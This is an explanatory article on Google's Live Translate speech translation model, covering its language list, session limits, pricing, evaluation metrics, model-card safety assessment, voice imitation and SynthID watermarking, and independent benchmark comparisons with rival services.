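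They also leave developers with no way to correct predictable mistakes. If Tom's company sells a product called Harbour, the model might translate the name into Polish as *port*, and the developer can't tell it to keep the original because Google provides no glossary. Polish also has formal and informal ways of saying "you", and Marta may be a client whom Tom should address formally. A one-line instruction could specify which to use, but Live Translate doesn't accept instructions, so it has to infer the relationship from what it hears. Tom also can't give it the agenda, the slides or a list of attendees, as he might for a human interpreter.

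A custom vocabulary is technically possible in Google's audio models. Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, a Google transcription model, accepts up to 1,000 terms to help it recognise unusual words. But this solves only part of the problem, because a translation model can recognise "Harbour" correctly and still translate it as *port*.

A developer who needs a glossary can build a cascade around a text model that follows instructions. The cascade gives the developer control over terminology but has more parts to maintain. It also lacks automatic voice transfer, although Google's newer text-to-speech models can replicate a voice after a consent check.

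### The language list

Google lists 78 language entries for Live Translate, including separate ones for Brazilian and European Portuguese and for Simplified and Traditional Chinese. Merging each pair leaves 76 languages, so "more than 70" is accurate.

Google based the list on written language as well as speech, since it has separate entries for Simplified and Traditional Chinese, which differ only in writing. Choosing between them presumably changes the transcript, though it could also change the accent. The list doesn't mention Cantonese. Arabic has one entry, and Google doesn't specify which variety the model speaks, although a Moroccan and an Iraqi may struggle to understand each other's everyday speech. The list covers 22 of the European Union's 24 official languages, leaving out Irish and Maltese.

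The 76 listed languages make 2,850 pairs (76 × 75 / 2), or 5,700 if each direction counts separately. A service needs at least 64 languages to pass the 2,000 combinations that Google promised for Meet in June. Meet supported 63 in October, which make 1,953 pairs.

Adding one more language to the list would add 76 pairs, so a large number of pairs isn't evidence of separate work on each one. GeekRadar reports that Google's comparison of Live Translate with its successor covered only 12 language pairs, each in a single direction, or about 0.2% of the 5,700 possible directions. A hospital that needs Amharic translated into Finnish can learn from the list that the model will attempt it, but not how good the translation will be.

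Google says that automatic detection struggles with heavy accents, rapid switches between languages, and similar languages such as Spanish and Portuguese. The company says this should affect only the transcript of the original speech and leave the translation accurate. If a detection error did affect the translation, a session translating into Spanish with echo off might, for example, mistake Portuguese for Spanish and stay silent.

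### How long a session can last

The model has an input limit of 131,072 tokens and an output limit of 65,536. For billing, Google counts 25 tokens per second of audio. At that rate, the limits correspond to about 87 minutes of input audio and 44 minutes of output audio.

Live Translate sessions may be subject to the Live API's general time limits. According to Google's *Session management with Live API*, audio-only sessions last up to 15 minutes unless the developer turns on compression, and each connection lasts about ten minutes. Google illustrates these limits with a conversational model.

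The 15-minute limit is hard to reconcile with the token limits. Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API* attributes it to a context window (the amount of material a model can consider at once) of 128,000 tokens. But 15 minutes of audio at 25 tokens per second is only 22,500 tokens, or 45,000 if the translation also takes up space. Filling the window in that time would take about 142 tokens per second. The model may use more tokens internally than Google bills for, since Google's 2025 translation design used 160 per second for its output. Google may also have set the 15-minute limit cautiously, for other models. Until Google clarifies this, it is safer for developers to plan for the shorter limit.

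Google offers two ways around the time limits. With compression, the server drops the oldest part of a session when it gets too long, so the session can continue indefinitely. Translation rarely depends on what someone said an hour ago, but the model may lose a name or abbreviation that the speaker explained at the start. Session resumption lets the app continue the same session over a new connection. The server regularly sends the app a code, and the app sends back the latest one when it reconnects. The code stays valid for two hours after the session ends. Before closing a connection, the server warns the app how much time remains.

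Reconnecting is more awkward for a translator than for an assistant because the speaker keeps talking. The app has to either save speech during the gap and send it afterwards, which delays the translation further, or use the warning to reconnect during a pause. Google's guide to Live Translate doesn't mention compression or resumption, so developers will need to check that both work with this model.

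The developer who wanted text without a voice also asked on the forum whether Live Translate could run through a four-hour meeting. Someone, apparently from Google staff, replied that it should be feasible and that token limits shouldn't interrupt it, but that the developer should test it first. Four hours of speech is 360,000 tokens, almost three times the input limit, so the reply can be right only if the system discards older audio. If the ten-minute limit applies, the meeting would also need about 24 connections in a row.

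### Price

Google charges $3.50 per million tokens of audio input and $21 per million tokens of audio output. A minute of audio is 25 × 60 = 1,500 tokens, so the cost per minute is

input: 1,500 × $3.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.00525

output: 1,500 × $21 / 1,000,000 = $0.0315

The total is $0.03675 per minute, which Google rounds to $0.0368. An hour of continuous translation into one language costs about $2.21, 86% of which is for output. Google lists no separate charge for transcripts.

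The table applies these rates to one hour of conversation. The calculation assumes that the microphones stay on throughout, that people speak one at a time, without pauses and for equal shares of the hour, that each translation is as long as the original, and that Google doesn't charge for output while the model is silent.

| Setup | Sessions | Input minutes | Output minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
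| Lecture into one language | 1 | 60 | 60 | $2.21 |
| Two people sharing a microphone, echo off | 2 | 120 | 60 | $2.52 |
| Two people sharing a microphone, echo on | 2 | 120 | 120 | $4.41 |
| Four people and languages, mixed audio, echo off | 4 | 240 | 180 | $6.93 |
| Four people and languages, separate audio, echo off | 12 | 720 | 180 | $9.45 |
| Lecture into ten languages | 10 | 600 | 600 | $22.05 |

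Keeping the four speakers separate triples the number of sessions but raises the cost by only 36%, because the amount of translated speech stays the same. Translating the lecture costs $22.05 regardless of audience size, as long as the organiser can distribute each translation to everyone who needs it.

Google's price for Live Translate covers only the audio going in and out, which implies that the last minute of a long meeting costs the same as the first. For customers who reserve capacity on the Live API, however, a long conversation uses up capacity faster as it goes on, because Google counts the tokens in the session's memory again with each new request, according to *Provisioned Throughput for Gemini Live API*.

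Live Translate costs more per minute than Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, one of Google's conversational models, for which Google charges $3 per million tokens of audio input and $12 per million of output. A translation model also produces more audio than most assistants because it has to translate nearly all the speech it receives.

Google also offers Live Translate for free, with lower usage limits. It uses content from the free tier to improve its products, but not content from the paid tier. Anyone translating a medical appointment or a business negotiation therefore has good reason to pay the $2.21 an hour.

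## What Google tested and what it published

Google has published little about how well Live Translate translates, which mostly determines whether it is worth $2.21 an hour. In the June 2026 model card, Google DeepMind says it tested translation quality, latency and the naturalness of the speech. The card explains in general terms how Google measured them, but neither it nor the revised card from August contains any scores.

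Google used its own versions of the metrics to evaluate speech it generated through the Live API. The results would therefore apply most directly to developers, who use the same API. The Translate app and Meet may add their own delays.

### How Google scores a translation

Google measured translation quality with AutoMQM, in which a language model finds and classifies the errors in a translation. *The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as an automatic version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark errors by hand. Unlike many metrics, which produce only a single number, AutoMQM also shows which words lowered the score.

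For example, the system might translate the traveller's sentence from the taxi, *Ich habe den Schlüssel im Hotel vergessen* ("I left the key at the hotel"), as "I lost the keys at hotel".

The language model acting as judge receives the German sentence, the translation and, if one exists, a human reference translation. It must identify major errors, defined in the prompt as "actual translation or grammatical errors", and minor ones, which are small imperfections or matters of opinion. The prompt also includes a few translations that people have already marked. Fernandes and colleagues found that without these examples, the answers were uninformative or hard to parse. Performance improved as the number of examples rose to four, then levelled off.

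The judge lists each faulty stretch of words with a category and a severity. A fixed formula then calculates the score from that list, adding 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. A translation too garbled to mark up gets 25, the worst possible score, and a perfect one gets 0.

| Words | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lost" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
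| "keys" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Minor | 1 |
| "at hotel" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| Total | | | 7 |

The total depends heavily on how the judge rates severity. The missing "the" is a grammatical error, so a judge that followed the prompt literally would call it major. It might also call "keys" major, and the sentence would then score 15.

Professional translators also disagree about errors. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between pairs of MQM annotators of about 0.58 for English to German and 0.41 for Chinese to English, where 1 is perfect agreement.

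Fernandes and colleagues tested AutoMQM with PaLM-2, a family of Google language models from 2023. With the larger model and reference translations, AutoMQM ranked pairs of translation systems in the same order as human annotators 87.6% of the time. Its scores for individual sentences were much less reliable, with a correlation with human scores of only 0.43 for English to German and 0.44 for Chinese to English. It caught more than half of the words in major errors, but it also flagged too much, marking errors that were about five words long on average, compared with two for the human annotators.

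A current model would probably be a better judge than PaLM-2, though Google hasn't said which model it used. AutoMQM seems a sensible way to compare two versions of Live Translate, as long as Google averages the scores over many sentences.

An average can still hide a dangerous mistake. Suppose a doctor speaks 100 sentences to a patient. One translation is perfect except that it drops "don't" from "Don't take this with alcohol", so its average is 5 / 100 = 0.05 points per sentence. Another gets all the meaning right but has one clumsy phrase in every second sentence, so its average is 50 / 100 = 0.5. The first translation scores ten times better, although its mistake could hurt the patient. Google could use AutoMQM's list of errors to count the major ones separately, but the card doesn't include such a count.

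AutoMQM also works on text, so Google needed a transcript of the translated speech. Google doesn't explain in the card how it got this transcript. If it used the model's own transcript, the score would not reflect words that the model wrote correctly but pronounced badly. If it ran speech recognition on the audio, some recognition errors would count against the translation.

Google tested "a variety of language pairs and content types" but doesn't name them. This matters because the evidence for AutoMQM covers few languages. Fernandes and colleagues tested it only on English to German and Chinese to English. For Kazakh and Gujarati, they tested a simpler method in which the language model just gives each translation a score, and it did worse than an existing metric trained on human ratings. Even a published score would therefore be harder to trust for most of the languages on Google's list.

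### How Google measures the delay

Google measures initial latency with voice activity detection, software that detects when a recording contains speech. To measure word-level latency, Google matches each word of the original speech to its translation.

Suppose someone starts speaking at 0 seconds and says *Anna kommt morgen*, which the model translates as "Anna is coming tomorrow".

| German word | Word ends | Translation starts | Lag |
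|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.4 s | 2.6 s | 2.2 s |
| kommt | 0.9 s | 3.0 s | 2.1 s |
| morgen | 1.5 s | 4.2 s | 2.7 s |

The word-level latency is

(2.2 + 2.1 + 2.7) / 3 ≈ 2.3 seconds.

The initial latency, measured from the start of the German to the start of the translation, is 2.6 seconds. It is higher than the lag for *Anna* only because it includes the 0.4 seconds the speaker took to say the name. A company that compared its own word-level latency with a rival's initial latency would therefore seem slightly faster even if the two systems were equally fast.

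A mistake can also make the word-level figure look better. If the model leaves out "tomorrow", the listener doesn't learn when Anna is coming, and *morgen* has no translation to match. Google doesn't explain how it treats words without a match. If it ignores them, the average falls to 2.15 seconds.

A model can also lower its latency figure by guessing a word before the speaker finishes it. In *Ich habe das Buch gestern gelesen*, a model might output "read" at 1.7 seconds, before the speaker finishes *gelesen* at 2.0, which gives that word a lag of −0.3 seconds. The gain is real if the guess is right, but some guesses are wrong, so a latency figure is hard to judge without an accuracy score for the same recordings.

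The average also doesn't show whether the delay grows during a session. Google claimed at launch that the model stays a few seconds behind "throughout the session". A model that was two seconds behind in the first half of a lecture and six seconds behind in the second would average about four. To support its claim, Google would have to publish the delay at different points in a long session.

It would also have to publish results by language, because the differences can be large. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) reports both latency and translation quality for several systems. ByteDance's Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 had a delay of 5.3 seconds from English into Chinese, 7.9 into German and 9.4 into Japanese. A similar table for Live Translate would be more useful than describing the delay as "a few seconds".

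### How Google judges the voice

Google tested naturalness with "established speech synthesis quality metrics", which the card doesn't name. The metrics cover choppy audio, unwanted sounds and "voice drift", a change in the output voice during a session.

These checks don't appear to compare the translated voice with the original speaker's, so a model that gave everyone the same smooth stock voice could pass them all. Although Google advertises voice transfer, the card describes no test of it. Google may well have run one, but it has published no measure of how closely the voices match.

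### The missing scores

The August card omits the descriptions of all three tests. Google DeepMind writes only that it evaluated Live Translate "across a range of benchmarks" and refers readers to a separate document, "Evals & Methodology", for details. Web searches don't turn up this document, so it is unclear whether it contains scores or which languages and rival systems it covers.

Google has been more open about related models. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Model Evaluation* (2026) gives results for one of its conversational audio models on three benchmarks, two of them run by outside companies. Scale AI tested the model on long spoken conversations, where it scored 36.1%, up from 21.5% for an earlier Google model. Artificial Analysis tested it on questions about audio recordings, where the score rose from 90.7% to 95.9%. Google ran the third benchmark, on multi-step travel bookings,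 where the score rose from 71.5% to 90.8%. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, the model card for a general-purpose model, also includes results and links to a page about the methods.

The lack of scores doesn't mean Live Translate did badly. There are fewer public leaderboards for live speech translation than for conversational models, so Google may have had no convenient outside result to quote. But it could have published its own AutoMQM and latency figures. Until it publishes them, nobody outside the company can check the tests behind its accuracy claims, and the outside scores are better evidence.

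### The faults Google admits

Google acknowledges problems with the voice, with language detection and with background sound.

The voice can shift after a long pause or get stuck on one speaker in rapid exchanges. Google's developer guide adds that the model may "assign the wrong gender based on how the speech starts". The model apparently chooses a voice very early, when it may have heard only a hesitant murmur. In *Field report*, a post on Google's developer forum, developers who translate church services also describe the voice drifting within a session.

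A wrong guess about gender could also affect the words. "I forgot" is *zapomniałem* in Polish if a man says it and *zapomniałam* if a woman does. English uses the same form for both, so a model translating Tom's words into Polish has to infer his gender, and his voice is an obvious clue. Google mentions only problems with the voice, so it isn't clear whether the model also chooses the wrong word forms.

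Both cards list non-native accents as one of the things that can confuse language detection, and these accents are common in international meetings, where people most need translation. The developer guide states that the translation should still be accurate when detection makes errors, but neither card includes this statement.

Google is also more cautious about noise in the cards than in the launch post. In the post, it promised that applications could handle "loud, unpredictable environments". According to the cards, Google designed the model to filter out background noise, but some sound may get through. A taxi's radio is probably harder to filter out than its engine, because the radio may be playing speech.

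The list doesn't include wrong translations, the most obvious possible error. Both cards refer readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for other limits. The omission is not evidence that Live Translate rarely gets the meaning wrong. Google warns in its August card that its two new transcription models may hallucinate, that is, write down things nobody said. Those models share a basis with Live Translate, and a translation model has even more opportunity to add things.

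### What changed between the cards

The August card covers Live Translate and the two transcription models together. Several details about Live Translate changed.

| | June card | August card |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Audio | Audio and text |
| Tests | Description of three qualities | Reference to a separate document |
| Voice faults | Voices may shift, change gender or get stuck | Voices may shift or get stuck |
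| Intended use | "human-like spoken responses" | "spoken responses" |
| Knowledge cutoff | None given | January 2025 |
| Stronger models in the safety assessment | Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash |

Google may have fixed the gender problem in the third row between June and August, but the August card reports no fix and no new test. The change in wording could simply be the result of editing, since a voice that changes gender is one kind of voice that shifts. Google also deleted "human-like", which could be editing too and isn't evidence that the voices became less human.

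Developers can't count on the text input added in the August card. The developer guide states that the model doesn't support it, and Google's model page for the API still listed only audio in September. The card gives "audio and text" as the input for all three models, so Google may have copied the phrase from one to another. Or the model may be able to accept text, but Google hasn't made this available. If text input worked, developers could perhaps use it to give the model a glossary or an agenda.

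The knowledge cutoff is the date when the model's training data ends. The model may not recognise the names of companies, medicines or politicians that became known after January 2025, and it cannot look them up.

### The safety assessment

Both cards include a "frontier safety assessment", which concerns catastrophic misuse of AI. Google's policy on such risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, defines Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could let a model cause severe harm, for example by giving serious help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems.

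For Live Translate, Google relied on tests of stronger models. In June it argued that Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think, a mode for longer reasoning, was its most capable model and had not reached any of the critical levels. Google's assessments showed that Live Translate was less capable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it was unlikely to reach those levels either.

This is a reasonable argument about dangerous knowledge. Live Translate doesn't take instructions or answer questions, so a person who wants help with a weapon would get much more from an ordinary chatbot.

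However, the June argument relies on treating capability as a single scale, and Live Translate can speak in a voice like the user's, which Gemini 3 Pro, the model it is based on, can't do. A weaker model with a new ability isn't automatically safer. Google addresses this better in the August card, where it states that none of the three audio models has "meaningful new" capabilities relevant to Google's thresholds, compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash. That answers the objection for those thresholds, though Google gives no details of its assessment.

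Google also describes more ordinary safety work, including automated tests, human evaluation and a review before release. The August card adds red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce unsafe output. Neither card gives the results of this work.

The cards also don't explain how the safety policies apply to translation. A developer might want a chatbot to avoid repeating a threat, but someone who is threatened during a call needs an accurate translation, and would have no way to know if Live Translate softened the words.

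The frontier assessment doesn't cover everyday harm from translation mistakes. By omitting the doctor's "don't", a model could put a patient in hospital without being near a critical capability level. Google's AutoMQM tests are more relevant to this risk, but without scores, readers can't tell how often such mistakes occur or in which languages.

### Imitated voices

*SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of audio watermarks, mentions a case in which scammers used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and told an employee to transfer $243,000. Live Translate would be a poor tool for this because, according to Google's documentation, it can't read out typed text and it copies the voice of whoever is speaking, so a scammer would still sound like themselves in the translation. Whether the model accepts text also matters because a model that could speak typed words in a copied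 voice would be much easier to misuse.

Voice transfer also makes ordinary mistranslations more awkward. Suppose Tom says "We can't deliver by March" and the model drops the "can't". Marta then hears a promise to deliver by March in a voice very like Tom's. She might have been more inclined to check if the voice had been obviously artificial. If she records the call, Tom will also seem to make the promise on the recording.

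Google's developer guide doesn't describe a setting to turn off voice transfer or a consent check like the one for Google's newer text-to-speech models. The difference is understandable, because people who talk to a translator usually know it is there. But in a meeting, the person who sets up the translation may not be the person whose voice it copies.

### How SynthID marks the audio

Google's main safeguard against misuse of the voices is its inaudible watermark, SynthID.

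Google DeepMind explained the method in 2024, when it was using SynthID to mark AI-generated music. The software turns the sound wave into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is at each moment. It adds the watermark to the chart and then turns the chart back into sound, keeping the change inaudible. A detector later looks for the watermark at different points in the recording. Because the watermark is part of the sound, it can survive conversion to another file format, which often strips out labels stored alongside the audio.

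That explanation was about music tracks, which can be complete before the software watermarks them. Live Translate has to send its audio while the speaker is still talking, and Google hasn't explained how it watermarks live audio. Other systems show that this is feasible. *CallShield* (2026) describes a research system that marks speech in 40-millisecond pieces without needing the audio that follows. ElevenLabs, a company that sells AI voices and has adopted SynthID, reports that the watermark doesn't delay the start of the audio.

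Anyone can now check a recording for a SynthID watermark on Google's SynthID Detector website. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced the site's launch on 7 October. The site recognises media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and *Google SynthID* (Google DeepMind) lists Apple as coming soon. According to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), the site reports whether it has found the watermark and, for audio, in which segments.

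The Gemini app can do a similar check, but only for content from Google's AI. It accepts audio files up to one hour long and allows about ten audio checks in 24 hours, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

A positive result is fairly strong evidence that AI generated or edited the recording, though false alarms occur in very rare cases, according to the Detector's FAQ. The result doesn't show whether anyone did anything wrong. The Polish version of Tom's words carries the watermark whether the translation is perfect or means the opposite of what he said. If echo is on and Marta greets Tom in English, the model generates a copy of her greeting, which should also carry the watermark even though she said exactly those words.

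A negative result is harder to interpret. In a passage about images and video, the Gemini help page says that a missing watermark means Google's AI didn't create the file. That is too strong, because the same page says the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. Rijo reports that the Detector's FAQ is more cautious, saying a missing watermark doesn't entirely rule out AI. The file may have come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, or someone may have altered it heavily.

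### How well the watermark survives

Google DeepMind claimed in 2024 that the audio watermark survives added noise, MP3 compression and speed changes. ElevenLabs found a high detection rate and few false alarms in its own tests. Neither company gave figures, and Rijo notes that the Detector's documents contain no accuracy rates. According to the FAQ, users should submit the highest-quality file available because heavy compression and editing make detection less accurate.

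Research on other audio watermarks is a reason for caution. Wen and colleagues tested nine, not including SynthID, against many distortions, including playing the sound aloud and recording it again, and none survived all of them. In *CRAW*, Chernin and Fetaya (2026) write that watermarks added after speech is generated can fail when the audio passes through AI-based compression or noise reduction, both of which are part of ordinary transmission. Google's 2024 description of SynthID fits this type of watermark, but that doesn't show that SynthID has the same weakness.

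Chernin and Fetaya developed a watermark that withstands such processing better. In *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, Juvela (2026) found that training a watermarking system on the right AI-based compression methods can help its watermarks survive other such methods too. Google may have made similar improvements to SynthID since 2024 without publishing them.

Phone calls are especially difficult for watermarks. Live Translate's output, at 24,000 measurements per second, can represent frequencies up to 12,000 Hz. A traditional phone line uses 8,000 measurements per second and carries nothing above 4,000 Hz, so it discards the top two thirds of that range, along with any part of the watermark there. For this reason, *CallShield* proposes a watermark designed specifically for narrow phone channels. Google hasn't published how well SynthID survives a phone line.

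### What a listener can do during a call

SynthID is currently almost no help to someone listening on a live call, because they would need to record the call and upload the file to check for the watermark. By then, they may already have acted on what they heard. A phone app couldn't easily check every call either, because Google's terms for the Detector prohibit automated bulk checks.

Automatic checks during calls are possible in principle. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes a research system for smartphones that detects its own watermark in real time. In clean audio, it found 93% of the marked speech and raised a false alarm on 1% of the rest. It also worked well with common distortions and high-quality internet calls, but heavy call compression weakened it considerably.

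Even at those rates, warnings on ordinary phones could often be wrong or unhelpful. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 calls contain a marked AI voice, and the rates apply to whole calls. The phones would correctly flag 93 of the 100 and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the warnings would be false. Marta might only learn from a correct warning that Tom is using a translator, which she probably already knows.

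A scammer would probably use a tool that adds no watermark, so Marta's phone would give no warning. *CallShield* instead has the two phones confirm who is calling by exchanging messages hidden in the sound of the call, so a caller who can't prove their identity stands out. For Live Translate, a spoken notice at the start of the call would be simpler. It could tell Marta that she is hearing a translation in an imitation of Tom's voice and should confirm anything important in writing.

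## Independent benchmark tests and rival services

Google hasn't published scores for Live Translate, but Deng and colleagues have. In November 2026 they compared it with three commercial rivals and two open models, including their own Babelfish, on English and Chinese speech. Live Translate kept up with long recordings better than the other commercial services. Its translations were the worst of the six or about average, depending on the metric and the direction of translation.

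### Rivals, languages and prices

OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-Translate on 7 May 2026, a month before Live Translate came out. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), the model translates speech from more than 70 languages, but into only 13.

The Chinese technology company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate on 19 September, according to Yicai's *同声传译大模型Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate正式发布* (2026). Alibaba Cloud's *Speech-to-speech overview* lists 60 languages for the model. It can produce speech in 29 of them and in four regional varieties of Chinese, but only text in the other 31. Greek, Hungarian and Romanian are text-only, whereas Google lists all three for Live Translate. Qwen also accepts images, so in principle it could use a speaker's slides.

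Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and also copies the speaker's voice. Developers access it through ByteDance's cloud platform, Volcano Engine.

Some services are cheaper. Soniox, a speech technology company, advertises spoken translation in more than 60 languages for about 88 cents an hour, though Deng and colleagues didn't test it.

| Service | Languages understood | Languages spoken | Price per hour of continuous speech |
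|---|---|---|---|
| Live Translate | 76 | 76 | $2.21 |
| GPT-Realtime-Translate | 70+ | 13 | $2.04 |
| Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate | 60 | 29 | about $1.54 |
| Soniox | 60+ | 60+ | about $0.88 |

Live Translate's clearest advantage over its two big rivals is the number of languages in which it can produce speech. Counting each direction separately, it offers spoken translation for 5,700 language pairs, compared with 1,711 (29 × 59) for Qwen and about 897 (13 × 69) for OpenAI's model.

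The figure for Qwen comes from Le Fil IA's *Qwen publie Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate, un modèle d'interprétation en temps réel* (2026), an article on a French news site written by AI agents. Alibaba charges more per token than Google, at $7.50 per million tokens of audio input and $30 per million of output. The software company Fora Soft lists the same prices. Qwen can therefore be cheaper per hour only if Alibaba counts fewer tokens per second of audio. If input and output use the same number of tokens, $1.54 an hour works out at about 11 tokens per second for each, compared with Google's 25.

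The hourly price also makes OpenAI's model look cheaper than it may be in practice. OpenAI's developer page for *gpt-realtime-translate* lists a flat price of $0.034 per minute of audio, while Google charges separately for input and output speech. If a microphone stays on for an hour and Google charges nothing for output while its model is silent, Live Translate costs $0.315 for input and up to $1.89 for output. If OpenAI bills all 60 minutes, its model costs $2.04, so Live Translate is cheaper unless translated speech fills more than 91% of the hour. Two people who share a microphone need two sessions, which would cost $4.08 with OpenAI and $2.52 with Google.

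### How the scores work

Deng and colleagues measured translation quality in three ways, including two metrics called COMET and CometKiwi. COMET is a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation, based on the original sentence, the system's translation and a human reference translation. CometKiwi predicts ratings without the reference, so a system's score isn't lowered for wording a sentence differently from one particular translator. Deng and colleagues multiplied both scores by 100, but a COMET score of 83 doesn't mean that 83% of the translation is right. The scores are mainly useful for comparing systems on the same material.

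BLEU involves no judgement of meaning. It counts how many sequences of one, two, three and four words in the system's translation also occur in the reference:

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words that match, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on. B penalizes translations shorter than the reference and equals 1 otherwise.

Take the traveller from the taxi again, with the reference "I left the key at the hotel".

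| Translation | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I lost the key at the hotel | 6/7 | 4/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 64 |
| I left my key at the hotel | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 49 |

The wrong translation scores 15 points more than the right one because "my" interrupts more of the matching sequences than "lost" does. BLEU pools its counts over a whole test set, which evens out some of this, but it doesn't distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so Deng and colleagues matched mostly sequences of characters.

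For the delay they used LAAL, which compares the system with an imaginary translator who starts at the same moment as the speaker and finishes at the same moment, speaking at an even pace. If the recording lasts T seconds, the system's translation has N words and the reference has R, this translator would start word i at

dᵢ* = (i − 1) × T / max(N, R).

LAAL is the average of dᵢ − dᵢ*, where dᵢ is the amount of audio the system has received when it outputs word i. The average covers the words up to and including the first one that the system outputs after receiving the whole recording.

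Suppose *Anna kommt morgen nach Berlin* ("Anna is coming to Berlin tomorrow") takes 3 seconds to say. The translation and the reference both have six words, so the ideal output times for the words are half a second apart. The system outputs "Anna" after 1 second and "is coming" after 1.5 seconds, then waits for the end of the sentence.

| English word | Ideal time | Audio received | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
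| Anna | 0.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| is | 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
| coming | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | 0.5 s |
| to | 1.5 s | 3.0 s | 1.5 s |

LAAL = (1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5 + 1.5) / 4 = 1.0 second

"Berlin" and "tomorrow" don't count, because the recording was already over when "to" came out.

The max(N, R) in the formula stops a system from looking fast by being wordy. Suppose the system had said "Anna is actually going to be coming to Berlin tomorrow", which has ten words. An older version of the measure used only the length of the reference, so the ideal times would still be half a second apart, and "be", the sixth word, would be due at 2.5 seconds. A system that output this unnecessary word after 1.5 seconds would get a lag of minus one second. LAAL spaces the ten words 0.3 seconds apart, so "be" is due at 1.5 seconds and its lag is zero.

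### The Babelfish test

The 11 test sets contain 23,721 recordings in total. Seven sets test English into Chinese and four test Chinese into English. Most recordings are single sentences read aloud, from the public collections FLEURS and CoVoST 2. The rest, which are more like real use, are talks from a computational linguistics conference, scientific talks from the MCIF collection, and spontaneous speech on ten subjects from the RealSI collection.

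Between 30 October and 1 November 2026, Deng and colleagues streamed the audio to the four commercial services at normal speed and collected the returned text. They ran the two open models, Babelfish and Hy-SimulMT, in a simulation on their own computers.

Three of the sets are long, uncut recordings, the closest match to a meeting or lecture. Each table cell gives the COMET score, then the average lag.

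| System | Scientific talks, into Chinese | RealSI, into Chinese | RealSI, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babelfish | 86.8 (1.50 s) | 82.8 (1.74 s) | 77.8 (1.97 s) |
| Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate | 86.6 (4.07 s) | 82.2 (3.69 s) | 77.5 (3.56 s) |
| Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | 86.2 (2.51 s) | 81.7 (2.78 s) | 78.0 (2.82 s) |
| Hy-SimulMT | 85.2 (2.15 s) | 79.4 (2.66 s) | 75.1 (1.91 s) |
| GPT-Realtime-Translate | 84.1 (4.50 s) | 77.5 (4.86 s) | 74.5 (4.15 s) |
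| Live Translate | 83.1 (1.98 s) | 76.3 (2.24 s) | 72.2 (2.06 s) |

Live Translate had the lowest lag of the four commercial services on all three sets, and the lowest COMET score of all six systems. Differences in speed can explain only part of the gap in COMET scores. Seed was only 0.5 to 0.8 seconds slower than Live Translate and scored 3 to 6 points higher, while OpenAI's model took more than twice as long as Live Translate and scored 1 to 2 points higher.

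Deng and colleagues also cut the RealSI recordings into sentences and tested those separately, which shows how continuous speech affects each service. Live Translate was faster on the uncut recordings, where its lag fell from 2.74 seconds to 2.24 into Chinese and from 2.80 to 2.06 into English. The other three commercial services were all slower on the uncut recordings. Qwen's lag into Chinese, for example, rose from 2.18 seconds to 3.69.

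One likely reason is that Live Translate is slow to start. Google has implied that it takes more than three seconds to begin speaking, and a system that receives one sentence at a time has to start again with each one. On seven of the eight sentence sets, its lag was the second-longest of the four commercial services.

Live Translate was about as accurate on the uncut recordings as on the same speech split into sentences. Its COMET score into Chinese was 76.3 on the uncut recordings and 75.6 on the separate sentences, and into English it was 72.2 and 72.3. So the length of the recordings doesn't explain why it came last in the table.

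The comparison also casts some doubt on Alibaba's advertised lag. Alibaba says its new model cut the average from 2.8 to 2.3 seconds. Deng and colleagues measured 2.30 seconds on FLEURS sentences translated into Chinese, but between 3.56 and 4.07 seconds on long recordings.

### Why the ranking depends on the metric

By BLEU, Live Translate does much better. These are the three quality scores for the scientific talks.

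| System | COMET | CometKiwi | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babelfish | 86.8 | 79.7 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3.8-LiveTranslate | 86.6 | 78.5 | 45.1 |
| Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | 86.2 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| Hy-SimulMT | 85.2 | 76.9 | 52.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-Translate | 84.1 | 76.7 | 38.4 |
| Live Translate | 83.1 | 74.2 | 48.3 |

Live Translate moves from last place to third, and Babelfish from first to fifth. Live Translate comes third by BLEU on all seven sets into Chinese, tying with Babelfish on one. It beats Qwen on all seven and Babelfish on five. It does worse into English, coming fifth on three sets and last on the fourth. It beats OpenAI's model on 10 of the 11 sets.

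Deng and colleagues think differences in wording account for some of the disagreement. A Chinese translation can use different characters from the reference and still be right, but BLEU would penalise it. They cite a large 2022 comparison of metrics, which found that neural metrics such as COMET match human judgements more closely. They also acknowledge that COMET and CometKiwi can miss omissions, and that only human evaluation would resolve the disagreement.

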